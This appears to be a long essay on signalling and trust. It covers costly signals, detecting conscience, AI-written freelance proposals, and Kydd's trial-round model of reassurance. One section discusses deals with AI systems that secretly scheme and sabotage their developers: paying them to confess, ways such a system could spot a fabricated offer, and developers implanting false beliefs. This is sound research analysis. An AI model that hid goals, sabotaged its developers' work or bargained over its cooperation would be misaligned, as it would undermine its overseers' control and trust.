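Some evidence takes an honest party almost no effort to provide because he acquired it for other reasons. A dog breeder can show a buyer the litter in his kitchen in ten minutes, while a bluffer would first have to obtain a litter. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can alter, from indices such as age, which they cannot. He adds that something alterable can work as an index when nobody would acquire it just to send the signal. His example is owning a house, which would cost far more than anyone could gain by looking creditworthy.

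Przepiorka and Diekmann draw here on the economist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who call the hidden qualities that make a person trustworthy "krypta" and the observable features connected with them "manifesta". Beckert also uses these terms in *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets*. Mimics display manifesta without having the krypta, so a truster who relies on a sign has to decide whether to trust the sign as well as the person.

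A sign can be useful even if some bluffers copy it. Take the 600 honest parties and 400 bluffers from the unravelling example, where the payment settled at 46.7 and only 350 honest parties still made offers. Suppose every honest party can show a sign for free, and the cost of faking it is spread evenly among bluffers from 0 to 300. A bluffer fakes the sign if that costs less than the payment. Trusters who deal only with people showing the sign will pay about 84. At that payment, 112 bluffers fake the sign, and honest parties make up 84 per cent of those who show it. All 600 honest parties make offers, since their highest cost of performing is 80.

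The sign loses value as trusters rely on it more. If they paid 40 to people who showed it, only 53 bluffers would find it worth faking, compared with 112 at a payment of 84. Those 112 bluffers also waste about 4,700 in total on fakes, which add nothing to the value of trade. If a new technique cut every faking cost to a tenth, all 400 bluffers would copy the sign and the market would be back at 46.7.

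Relying on a sign also means refusing honest people who lack it. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) models this problem with contributions to a common good, which are normally a smaller sacrifice than repaying trust but a larger one in times of hardship. The model has two cooperative equilibria: one in which people excuse those who seem to have fallen on hard times, and one in which they demand a contribution regardless. The second seems unkind because it shuts out honest people who cannot contribute, but accepting excuses requires some way to check them. A truster who is told "I can't show you the dogs because my mother is ill" needs to be able to check the illness.

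A sign may also be evidence of the wrong quality. The litter of puppies in the kitchen proves that the breeder has dogs to deliver, but it is much weaker evidence that he will keep his word, since he can take payment from ten buyers for the same puppy.

### Conscience and detection

A reluctance to cheat is the quality that matters most and the hardest to see. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, suggests that it sometimes shows involuntarily. A blush can embarrass people by giving away a lie, but being known to blush can be a great advantage where people need to be trusted. Frank models which tastes would help people commit to actions that will later look unattractive, and the tastes that emerge are far from the selfish ones economists usually assume.

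This argument works only if trusters can see who has a conscience. If they cannot, they treat everyone alike, and under the payoffs above, at a payment of 60, a person with a conscience makes 10 while a bluffer makes 60. If they can, they deal only with people who have a conscience. Those people still make 10 and bluffers make nothing, so a person who could choose his own character would choose to have a conscience out of self-interest.

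A blush is a useful signal only if the truster already knows that the person blushes when lying. A stranger who calmly says that the puppy he is selling is in his kitchen may be telling the truth or may feel no shame about lying. A buyer who answers an online advertisement cannot see the seller's face at all.

People do seem to have something like Frank's conscience. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes an experiment by Cox in which some participants held money that a partner had chosen to send them, while others held similar sums that had not come from a partner. Both groups gave some away, but the first gave more. Being trusted apparently created an obligation beyond ordinary generosity.

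Güth and colleagues studied whether enough people would make the effort to look for a conscience in others if only those who looked could see it. In their model, people meet at random and take turns as truster and offerer. Some have a conscience and some do not. Separately, some give up part of their payoff to detect whether the other person has one, while others trust everyone or refuse everyone. Whichever kind does better becomes more common.

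Suppose that refusal leaves each side with 0.4, a kept promise gives each 0.8, and a cheat gets 1 while leaving the truster with nothing. The trust threshold is then 0.5. Suppose also that detection lowers a person's payoff by 0.1 in each trade where they are the truster.

If less than half of the population is honest, people who cannot tell honest partners from cheats refuse everybody. Those who can, the detectors, still trade with honest partners, so honest people do better than cheats and become more common. When more than half are honest, people who cannot tell the difference trust everybody, and cheats can exploit them. Honest people then do better than cheats only if more than a third of the population are detectors. But once more than three-quarters of the population are honest, checking costs more than it saves and detectors become rarer. When detectors fall below a third, cheats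 start to spread again, which makes checking worthwhile and lets the detectors recover. Güth and colleagues show that the share of detectors circles around one-third and the share of honest people around three-quarters, without settling there.

If detection cost more than 0.2 in this example, which is the value of knowing a partner's type at the trust threshold, checking would never be worthwhile, whatever the share of honest people. Detectors would die out, honest people would lose their advantage, and the cycle would not occur. For a truster with 40 to gain and 60 to lose, the corresponding limit is 24 if detection is perfect. If her judgement is right 80 per cent of the time, for honest and dishonest partners alike, the limit falls to 14.4.

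A few good judges can also help honest parties avoid costly signals. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to employers who have some direct information about applicants, some more than others. In equilibrium, some of the more productive workers skip the costly education and take jobs with the better-informed employers, who make a profit. An honest party who cannot afford a signal may likewise do better to look for a truster who can judge him.

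### When separation costs more than it saves

Honest parties can be worse off with a working signal than without one. Spence shows this with equal numbers of more and less productive workers. Without education as a signal, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With it, the less productive earn 1, and the more productive earn 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education, so both groups end up with less than 1.5.

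The same comparison works for trades of trust. Suppose performing costs every honest party 50 and is worth 100 to a truster, and trusters bid the payment up until they break even. Suppose also that a signal costs a bluffer 100, just enough to deter him, and costs an honest party 25. With the signal, an honest party receives 100, spends 50 on performing and 25 on signalling, and keeps 25. Without it, he receives 100 multiplied by the share of honest parties and spends 50 on performing.

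| Honest share of the population | Honest party's gain without the signal | Honest party's gain with the signal | Total gain per 1,000 people without | Total gain per 1,000 people with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 45 | 25 | 47,500 | 23,750 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 25 | 37,500 | 18,750 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 25 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| 0.4 | 0 (no trade) | 25 | 0 | 10,000 |

If more than three-quarters of people are honest, they do better without the signal, even though bluffers lower the price honest parties receive. This agrees with Spence's general rule that the better type can gain from signalling only if the worse type's share of the population exceeds the ratio of the signal's cost for the better type to its cost for the worse type. Here that ratio is one-quarter.

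When between one-half and three-quarters of parties are honest, the honest ones gain from the signal but the total falls. The signal stops bluffers from taking money, which is only a transfer, but it costs each honest party 25, which is a real loss. Przepiorka and Diekmann likewise prove that, in their model, when the share of honest offerers is above the trust threshold, the two sides together always gain more if nobody signals and trusters accept every offer. When fewer than half are honest, trade is possible only with the signal. A truster should therefore insist on the signal if they suspect three offers in five, but prefer that nobody signals if they suspect only one in twenty.

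The wasteful outcome can persist because each party is responding sensibly to the others. Once trusters read a missing signal as proof of bad faith, an honest party who stops signalling gets nothing, however rare bluffers are. *Conflicts, Assortative Matching, and the Evolution of Signaling Norms* (Holdahl and Wu, 2021) presents a model in which the better type keeps signalling even when the worse type has almost died out. Its motivating example is Polynesian tattooing, a painful and dangerous way for warriors to prove their courage. In the paper's simulation, the group that signals grows faster at first because its stronger members find one another, but by about the twenty-first generation the group that doesn't signal is larger.

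A signal can persist even when it doesn't separate honest parties from bluffers. Suppose 90 per cent of people are honest, the payment is 90, and trusters refuse anyone without a certificate that costs everybody 20. Both types buy it, which leaves honest parties with 20 after the cost of keeping their word and bluffers with 70. Trusters learn nothing from the certificate, but they would refuse any offerer who went without it. Spence notes that job requirements can likewise persist without conveying any information.

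A truster can make the signal unnecessary by announcing that she does not require it. If 95 per cent of people are honest and she offers to pay anyone 85, an honest party keeps 35 instead of 25, so the honest come to her along with the bluffers. The average trade is worth 95 to her, so she makes an average of 10. She has to make the announcement in advance, because until she does, only bluffers approach her without a signal. Spence similarly observes that coalitions might profitably form and upset a signalling equilibrium.

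Przepiorka and Diekmann tested their model on 172 students and university employees in Oxford. Before the truster decided, an offerer could buy a card for the truster to see, at any of eleven prices from 0 to 20. Only offerers who expected repeated deals could afford a card that cost more than 15. They made up a quarter of offerers in some sessions and half in others, below and above a threshold of 37.5 per cent.

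Offerers of the better type spent more on cards, and trusters trusted the buyers of expensive cards more often. But the cards did not raise the overall level of trust when a quarter of offerers were of the better type, and lowered it when half were. Trusters became suspicious of anybody who sent a cheap card, so offerers had to pay for trust they would otherwise have received free. The cards cost them 3.20 units each on average in the first case and 6.15 in the second, or about £0.64 and £1.23. Trusters gained much less than that, so combined earnings fell in both cases. Three smaller experiments in Russia and Switzerland, with a quarter of offerers of the better type, also found no increase in trust.

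Trusting without proof was safer in the experiment than Przepiorka and Diekmann had planned, because between 33 and 41 per cent of the offerers with only one deal to make kept their word anyway. The result is therefore weaker evidence about markets full of professional bluffers. An earlier experiment by Bolle and Kaehler, which Przepiorka and Diekmann review, came closer to the theory. In it, offerers could make a gift that only the honest type could afford. The theory predicted that gifts would distinguish honest offerers when they were rare and that nobody would give gifts when honest offerers were common, and the results roughly matched.

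A signal's cost to honest parties can matter more than how well it screens out bluffers. *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action* describes an experiment in which people could pay to join a group of declared cooperators before investing in a common pool. The group with the expensive signal invested the largest share of the money its members had left after paying. The group with the cheap signal let in more selfish players but earned the most, and many people who played cooperatively refused to pay the higher price.

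## When imitation costs almost nothing

A signal separates honest parties from bluffers only while it is hard to copy, and a new technology can make it easy to copy within months. Written job applications are the best-documented case. Until late 2022, a freelancer had to read an employer's advertisement and write a reply to show that he had read it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write that reply in seconds.

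The hidden type in this market is mostly ability rather than good faith. But an applicant who promises work he cannot do resembles a bluffer who lacks the means to perform, and he can send the employer the same words as an able worker.

### Tailored applications on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. Their sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some paying members a button that writes the proposal for them, and employers cannot see who used it.

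Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 2 on each of nine criteria. Five criteria concern tailoring, namely whether the worker had read the post, avoided stock phrases, understood the goal of the task, understood its difficulty and shown initiative. The other four concern general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring criteria count double, and the total runs from 0 to 18. A worker who changed less than 4 per cent of an old proposal before reusing it scores zero on all five tailoring criteria. In a small check, the model's grades differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' grades differed from each other.

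Before ChatGPT, proposals scored 5.2 on average, and workers took about a minute and a half to read the post and reply. The same worker scored higher on proposals he spent longer on. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher, about three points, improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting his price by $25.67. Hired workers with higher scores were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

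After March 2024, an improvement of one standard deviation in a proposal's score, now more than four points, was worth only $14.85. The value of a single point fell from about $9 to about $3, and scores no longer predicted five-star work. Proposals written with the site's button scored 11.9 on average, more than two standard deviations above the old average. Among these, proposals that took longer to write scored lower. The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted a good result almost as well as before, but employers cannot see that time and can no longer infer it from the proposal.

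### The market without the signal

To estimate who gets the work now that proposals are worth less, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. Each worker knows his own ability and what the job would cost him, and chooses a price and an amount of effort. Better workers find it easier to write a good proposal, as Spence's condition requires. The site's records give the chance of winning a job at each combination of price and effort. Assuming that each worker chose the best combination for himself, Galdin and Silbert inferred his cost and ability from his choice.

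They estimate that employers would pay $52.16 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. The correlation between ability and proposal score was 0.55. Reputation on the site, country and time of arrival together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in the ability that proposals revealed, so employers had little else to judge it by.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without informative proposals. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers could not make up for the loss by cutting their prices, because they tended to have higher costs. The chance of being hired fell most, by 24 per cent, for workers with both high ability and high costs. The honest parties with the highest costs were likewise the first to leave the unravelling market.

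Pay fell by 5 per cent, but the combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent. Employers did slightly better than before because lower pay more than made up for poorer work, whereas someone who trusts a bluffer gets no such compensation.

These hiring figures come from a simulation in which proposals reveal nothing, but real employers in 2024 still gave good proposals some weight. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the button's introduction on the same site, using 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. It measures tailoring by the keywords a proposal shares with the advertisement. Using the button raised this measure by 1.31 standard deviations, and workers who had previously written the least tailored proposals gained the most.

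The correlation between tailoring and a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, fell by 52 per cent. The drop came within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work. It also affected proposals written without the button, because employers could not tell them from those written with it. Workers who still wrote their own proposals therefore lost much of the credit for doing so. Employers gave more weight to reputation scores, and the correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22 per cent.

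Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of hires, in completed jobs or in pay. The finding on hires need not contradict the simulation, which predicted that the share of jobs filled would fall only from 40.9 per cent to about 40.2 per cent. Able workers can lose jobs to less able ones without changing the total. The predicted 5 per cent fall in pay is harder to reconcile with the findings, though the simulation removed the signal entirely and the button only weakened it. ChatGPT had also been available for almost five months when the button arrived, so some of the change may already have happened.

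### When cheap writing makes types easier to tell apart

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argue that AI can make a signal either more or less informative. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the sender's effort, the sender's expertise, the boost from AI and random noise. The reader cares only about expertise. Everyone makes the same effort in equilibrium, so AI's effect on the signal depends on how the boost relates to expertise.

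Suppose an expert's unaided pitch scores 6 and a novice's scores 4. If AI adds 1 point for the expert and 3 for the novice, both score 7 and the reader can't tell from the scores who is the expert. If it adds 3 for the expert and 1 for the novice, the gap grows from 2 points to 4.

An equal average boost for experts and novices still does some harm, because people differ in how well they use AI for reasons unrelated to their expertise. Let expertise, boost and noise all vary by the same amount. Without AI, a pitch removes half of the reader's uncertainty about expertise, measured by variance. The model then gives these results with AI:

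| Correlation between expertise and AI boost | Share of uncertainty that the pitch removes |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.37 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56% |

AI helps the reader in this example only if the correlation is above about 0.37. Cowgill and colleagues also find that an extremely negative relation can help. If AI improved novices' pitches so much that they looked more polished than the experts', a reader who knew this could treat polish as a bad sign.

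To test the model, Cowgill and colleagues had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and asked employers and investors to judge their expertise. ChatGPT made the pitches better but more alike, and the judges' errors grew by 4 to 9 per cent. Pitches by people with less expertise improved slightly more. The judges also wanted more evidence from other, costlier sources, such as background investigations. Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, however, experts gained much more than novices and the judges became more accurate. One plausible reason is that poor English had been hiding what the experts knew.

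In *Labor Market Signals*, the Tilburg economists Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues report field experiments in which ChatGPT improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. The gains were in standardized passages that recruiters care less about. The part explaining why the applicant wanted the job hardly changed, according to IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances*, a Dutch news report on the study. When recruiters learned that applicants might have used a language model, they valued good letters written by people more highly.

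This limit on what AI could imitate may not last. In *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, a newsletter item from the Shanghai university SUFE, one of the economists says the study probably understates the effect because it used ChatGPT 3.5. Later models write far better, and an applicant can easily tell one why he wants the job or ask it to invent a reason.

### What decides whether a signal survives

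A signal can become much cheaper and still work. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, point out that a signal stops working if AI lowers everyone's cost to the same level, but keeps some of its power if AI halves the cost for bluffers and honest parties alike. The signal in the earlier example costs a bluffer 100 and an honest party 25. If both costs halve, trusters can ask for twice as much of the signal, which brings the costs back to 100 and 25, so it works as well as before.

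The ratio of the two costs matters more than their level. In this example, an honest party can afford enough of the signal to deter a bluffer only if each unit costs him less than half of what it costs the bluffer. If AI cuts the cost of a unit from 100 to 10 for the bluffer and from 25 to 6 for the honest party, trusters need ten units to deter the bluffer. Those units cost the honest party 60, so he gives up even though each one costs him far less than before.

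Trusters also cannot ask for a stronger signal when it is already as strong as it can be, as with a cover letter that fits the job perfectly. Cowgill made a similar point in a podcast interview with Benzell and Fradkin, also called *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. He suggested that AI often helps weaker candidates more because many people already score close to the maximum on employers' tests, and that experts may pull further ahead on tasks with no such ceiling. His example was AI-generated art, where people who can describe a picture as a trained artist would get better results.

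*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) combines these effects in a model where applicants can prove their ability through written work, which AI can help with, and through something AI can help with less, such as a supervised work trial. When AI makes imitation easier, able applicants have to produce more written work to stand out, and this can take more effort than AI saves them. If standing out takes more effort than it is worth, able and less able applicants may submit the same application.

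A work trial can keep less able applicants from passing as able ones. Vaccari assumes that able applicants have a larger cost advantage in the trial than in written work. If everyone submitted the same application and employers could still accept a slightly longer trial, an able applicant could reveal his ability by offering one. The two types can therefore remain indistinguishable only when employers have no more capacity for trials. Galdin likewise suggests, in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, that employers filling more valuable jobs may need live conversations and perhaps live tests.

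A supervised trial is better evidence of skill than of intent. It can show that a roofer knows how to lay tiles, but not that he will come back after taking the advance. Wojtowicz and DeDeo discuss apologies as a signal of intent. To write a detailed apology himself, a person has to work out what he did wrong and whom he hurt, and care enough to spend the time. With a language model, he can produce the details without that thought or care. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people rated apologies as less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling and grammar made no difference.

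### An offer that anyone can fake perfectly

In the limiting case, a false offer is an exact copy of a true one. AI safety researchers discuss this case when asking whether a company could make deals with its own AI systems. They worry that a system might secretly pursue goals its developer never intended. Redwood Research's 2025 post *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying such a system to reveal this and to stop sabotaging its developer's work, perhaps by donating to a foundation that acts for the system. The developer is the offerer, and the system is the truster because it gives up its secret before it can be sure of the payment.

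No law protects the system from fraud, and it is poorly placed to judge the offer. Forethought's research note *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that developers select the information a system learns from and routinely test it with invented situations.

An objection to such deals from 2025, the strategy-stealing argument, has four premises:

1. For every honest offer, the developer could make a deceptive one that the system cannot tell from it.
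2. A system that cannot tell the two apart behaves the same way in response to both.
3. The deceptive offer costs less, because the developer never pays.
4. If two offers produce the same behavior, the developer should choose the cheaper one.

A rational developer therefore always deceives. A sophisticated system can follow the same reasoning, so it believes no offer, and the deception fails too.

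Premises 1 and 2 of the argument imply that the system can judge an offer only by the share of honest developers in the pool. Premises 3 and 4 set that share to zero by assuming that every developer cares only about cost. The puppy buyer refused every offer because of the same assumption about sellers. If some developers would keep their word out of conscience, the share is above zero, and the system may still do well to accept an offer it cannot verify.

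Premise 1 may also be false, because fabricators make mistakes. Somebody who invents a legal agreement hasn't gone through the process of drafting one, and may leave out a term that any real agreement would contain. The system can also ask for evidence that the developer did not prepare, such as a message from an outsider whose writing style it knows. If every real offer would pass its checks but only a quarter of fakes would, passing multiplies the odds that an offer is real by four. But developers can train false beliefs into a system directly, which could undermine the knowledge it uses for its checks.

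Premise 2 adds little to premise 1, since a system can respond only to differences it can perceive. But it also assumes that the system won't later learn the truth while the developer still needs its cooperation.

Premise 3 leaves out the effort and risk of deception. The developer has to fabricate evidence and keep it consistent, and a system that sees through the deception may quietly do its work badly. If the promised payment is small, the developer can be better off making it than faking it.

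Premise 4 compares the two offers without counting the chance that others will discover the deception. Later AI systems might learn of it from public records or from their training data, and refuse to make deals with the developer. Suppose the promised payment is 60, a convincing fake costs 20, and the developer has a one-in-four chance of being exposed and losing 200 in future deals. The deception then costs 70 on average, so even a developer without scruples would rather pay the 60.

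Forethought's draft policy tries to give a company more to lose from deception in this way. The company would use a special pair of markers only around true statements, with narrow exceptions, and publish regular reports on whether it had kept to this rule. It would not make false offers of cooperation to a system that did not know about the policy, and it would aim to compensate systems it had deceived. The policy helps only if the system believes the company has really adopted it. Forethought suggests adopting it early so that discussion of it builds up on the internet, because that discussion would be harder to fake than a single document.

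### Offers too generous to believe

A developer with little credibility could promise more. If the system loses 10 by revealing its secret, raising the promised payment from 100 to 1,000 lowers the probability of payment it needs to break even from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. But Redwood Research warns that implausibly high offers might reduce credibility.

A bluffer can promise any sum, while an honest party promises only what he is willing to pay. Suppose that a fifth of possible offerers are honest, that the most they would pay is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that bluffers will copy any offer. The pool at each promised payment then consists of all the bluffers and the honest parties who would pay that much.

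| Promised payment | Honest share of offers | Average value of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.7% | 3.3 |
| 50 | 11.1% | 5.6 |
| 80 | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 95 | 1.2% | 1.2 |

The value of a promise rises with its size up to about 53, then falls. If accepting costs the truster more than about 5.6, no promise is worth believing. The same reasoning applies to bargains. The breeder in the puppy example gives up $350 by parting with the dog and delivering it, so a stranger who asks $200 for one is either taking a loss out of unusual kindness or has no dog to sell.

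An immediate payment that the truster can check avoids the problem because she does not have to rely on a promise. Redwood Research recommends such payments when a system can show at once that a deal has improved its behavior. They suit the sale of something easy to verify, such as evidence of the system's own past sabotage, but not a promise of good conduct over many years, because the developer would then bear the risk. The system must also be able to keep what it receives. Money in a bank account that the developer opened for it is worth little if the developer can take it back, and AI systems have no legal right to own property. The system can be sure of such a payment only if it spends the money immediately.

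## Small first stakes and track records

A bluffer can easily copy a promise or a cover letter. To copy honest conduct, he has to keep his word for a while, and during that time the truster gets what he promised. She can therefore learn about an offerer by trusting him with something small first, or by finding out how he has treated other people. In Bracht and Feltovich's experiment, seeing what a partner had done last time helped investors far more than reading his message. But a patient bluffer can behave well until the stake is large enough to be worth stealing.

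### A trial round before the main one

The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied small first stakes between states. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and a 2005 book, he asks how two states that want peace, but suspect each other of wanting conquest, can learn that their suspicions are wrong. Each state is at risk, so each is both truster and offerer.

In Kydd's model, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. They see the result, then choose again. The first round is a trial for the main round, and each of its payoffs is *α* times the corresponding payoff in the main round. The trial's stakes are half as large as the main round's if *α* is 0.5 and twice as large if *α* is 2.

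Benign players would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and hostile players would rather exploit it. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model with these main-round payoffs, in dollars:

| What happens | Benign player gets | Hostile player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
| He defects, partner cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/3 | 1/3 |
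| He cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 0 |

In a single round, a hostile player earns 1/3 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever his partner does. A benign player earns 1/3 more by cooperating if his partner cooperates and 1/3 less if his partner defects, so his trust threshold is 1/2. Let *q* be the share of benign players among possible partners. If *q* is below 1/2, benign players defect in a single round, and two who meet earn 1/3 each instead of the 1 they would each earn by cooperating.

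A trial round can help benign players if they cooperate in it and hostile players defect. Each player then knows his partner's type before the main round, in which two benign players cooperate again and everyone else defects. This pattern lasts only if cooperating in the trial leaves a benign player better off than defecting would, and a hostile player worse off.

Cooperating in the trial brings benign and hostile players the same expected benefit later, 2*q*/3. With probability *q* the partner is benign and will cooperate in the main round, where the player earns 1 instead of 1/3. A benign player earns the 1 by cooperating too, and a hostile player earns it by exploiting the partner.

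The cost of cooperating in the trial differs between the types. A hostile player gives up *α*/3 whoever his partner is, so he prefers to defect if *α*/3 is at least 2*q*/3, which means

*α* ≥ 2*q*.

A benign player gains *α*/3 if his partner is benign and loses *α*/3 if his partner is hostile. On average, cooperating costs him *α*(1 − 2*q*)/3. He accepts that cost if it is no more than 2*q*/3, which means

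*α* ≤ 2*q*/(1 − 2*q*).

If *q* is 1/2 or more, cooperating costs him nothing on average, and the trial stake has no upper limit.

| Share of benign players *q* | Smallest trial that separates the types | Largest trial that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0204 |

Kydd concludes that benign states can always find a suitable trial, however little they trust each other, and the algebra supports this. Spence's condition holds here too, since a benign player loses only 1 − 2*q* times as much by cooperating as a hostile one does. But that fraction approaches 1 as trust falls, so the range of suitable trials narrows quickly. Its width is 4*q*²/(1 − 2*q*), which shrinks to less than a quarter of its previous value each time *q* halves.

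A narrow window is easy to miss because players have to estimate *q*. Suppose the true share is 0.1 and two benign players both think it is 0.13. They would look for a trial between 0.26 and 0.35, but every value in that range is too large for the true share. This problem does not arise in the model, which assumes that everybody knows *q*.

If the trial is too small, hostile players cooperate in it at least some of the time, so cooperation is weak evidence of good faith. If it is too large, benign players defect too. A trial of the right size can also fail, because if everyone expects everyone else to defect in both rounds, nobody gains by cooperating alone. Universal defection is therefore an equilibrium whatever the stakes, though Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic for players who trust each other enough to do better.

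### Benign players who still failed to cooperate

Yoder and Haynes ran the game at Purdue University with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations. For each game the computer paired two players at random, assigned each a type and told both the chance that the other was benign (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3). The trial stake ranged from 0.2 to 2. After the trial, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and said how sure they were.

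The size of the trial mattered in the way Kydd predicted. Fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in a trial of 0.2 were benign, compared with nearly 85 per cent in a trial of 2. Larger trials also put benign players off, so mid-sized trials were the most useful. Benign pairs cooperated in the main round most often after a trial of 0.6, and markedly less often after a trial of 0.2 or 2.

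Even at 0.6, only just over 40 per cent of benign pairs cooperated in the main round. The model predicted that all of them would in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stake. The highest rate in any combination was 54 per cent, when two-thirds of players were benign and the trial was as large as the main round. When only a third were benign, benign pairs cooperated only 20 to 40 per cent of the time for trials of 0.4 to 1, although the window for that level of trust opens at 0.67.

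Much of the shortfall began in the trial. In many conditions, a benign player would have earned more by cooperating in the trial, given how other participants actually played, yet benign players in these conditions still defected 43.4 per cent of the time. Both players in a pair must take the risk, and if each does so 57 per cent of the time, both do so only about 32 per cent of the time. When two-thirds of players were benign and the trial was 0.6, cooperating in it brought an expected $0.91, compared with $0.65 for defecting.

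Offensive realists, a group of international relations theorists, would have expected many of these failures. They hold that a state can never be confident of another's intentions and has to plan for the worst. Their objection to trial rounds is known as the Goldilocks problem. When states are insecure, a cooperative gesture is too dangerous even for a benign state, and when they are secure, a hostile state will make the same gesture to lull its rival. Offensive realists argue that the conditions in between rarely, if ever, occur.

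The experiment supports part of this objection. Distrust did make reassurance harder, as the realists say, and as one would expect given that the window narrows when trust falls. But participants still became more confident in a partner after he cooperated, and their confidence rose more when the trial stake was larger. Some benign players were more pessimistic than others. Those who defected in the trial when cooperating would have been to their advantage raised their estimate that a partner was benign by an average of 19 percentage points after seeing him cooperate, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated. They also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65 per cent of the time compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators.

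Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as an account of what rational states must do, but may describe how some people behave. They acknowledge that some of the defectors may simply have disliked risk. Students playing for a dollar may also differ from foreign ministers, who have more practice and more to lose. Practice within the experiment did not change behavior between the early and late games.

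### Letting the players choose the stakes

Yoder and Haynes assigned the players' types and the size of the trial, whereas in ordinary life people bring their own characters and choose their own stakes. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, let students at the University of Wisconsin do both in a two-round game with a fixed total at stake. In each round a player could take some tokens for himself or give his partner three times as many. Each player proposed how to divide the total between the rounds, and the computer used one of the two proposals. In earlier sessions the computer had picked the division at random.

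Joint earnings were highest when a little over a third of the total was at stake in the first round, whether the computer or the players had chosen the division. That makes the first round a little over half as large as the main round, which is close to the best trial size in the Purdue experiment. The share of players who put the smaller stake first rose with practice, from an average of 36 per cent in the first six games to 54 per cent in the last six.

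In the last ten games, pairs earned about 19 per cent more from fairly even divisions when a player had proposed them than when the computer had imposed the same ones, a gain that theory did not predict. Players who had proposed a fairly even division were also much more likely to cooperate in the first round after learning that their partner had proposed one too. They seem to have taken a moderate proposal as a sign of good character.

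A bluffer could learn to make the same proposal. In the equilibrium that Andreoni and colleagues describe, every type of player proposes the best division, so a proposal reveals nothing about the player's type. The extra cooperation therefore depends on bluffers not having learned this yet, which is plausible among students who play twenty games but less so among professional cheats.

### When only one side is exposed

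In Kydd's model, a hostile player has a reason to defect early because his partner may also be hostile, in which case good behavior in the trial gains him nothing later. A bluffer in a trade of trust lacks this reason. For example, a roofer who plans to disappear with a homeowner's money knows that she will pay.

Suppose the main job pays 60 in advance and costs 50 to do properly, and the homeowner first tries the roofer on a job *α* times as large, with pay and cost scaled to match. If a dishonest roofer cheats on the trial, he gets 60*α* and no more work. If he does it properly, he earns 10*α*, then takes 60 for the main job and vanishes. He does better by waiting whenever *α* is less than 1.2, so the trial would have to be larger than the main job to expose him.

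A small trial job, such as mending a gutter, still protects the homeowner against some bluffers. It screens out those who have no tools and those who are unwilling to wait for the main job. She also gets her gutter mended, even if a bluffer does it. But a competent and patient bluffer passes the test, and she trusts the remaining roofers more only because the other bluffers have dropped out.

She can make a bluffer less willing to wait for the main job by making that job uncertain. If she gives it to a roofer who passed the trial with probability *r*, a bluffer cheats on the trial when *α* is at least 1.2*r*. If the trial is a fifth the size of the main job, *r* can be at most one in six. She would learn who was honest, but she would have to refuse the main job to at least five out of six roofers who had earned it.

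*Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) finds the same tension in foreign policy. A state that strictly rewards cooperation gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate, so cooperation reveals less about their intentions. If it rewards cooperation less strictly, it learns more but loses the cooperation a hostile state would have supplied in the meantime. The article's example is British policy before the First World War. Strict rewards suit a truster who mostly wants good conduct now, but learning about the other side matters more if she will soon have to stake everything on one decision.

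### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd uses the model to interpret the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985, needed to convince the United States that his country no longer wanted to expand. He signed a treaty in 1987 to scrap medium-range missiles, withdrew the army from Afghanistan, announced in 1988 that he would cut half a million troops without asking for anything in return, and in 1989 let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. On Kydd's reading, these steps worked because they were too risky for an expansionist leader to take, yet each was small enough for a leader who wanted only security to accept.

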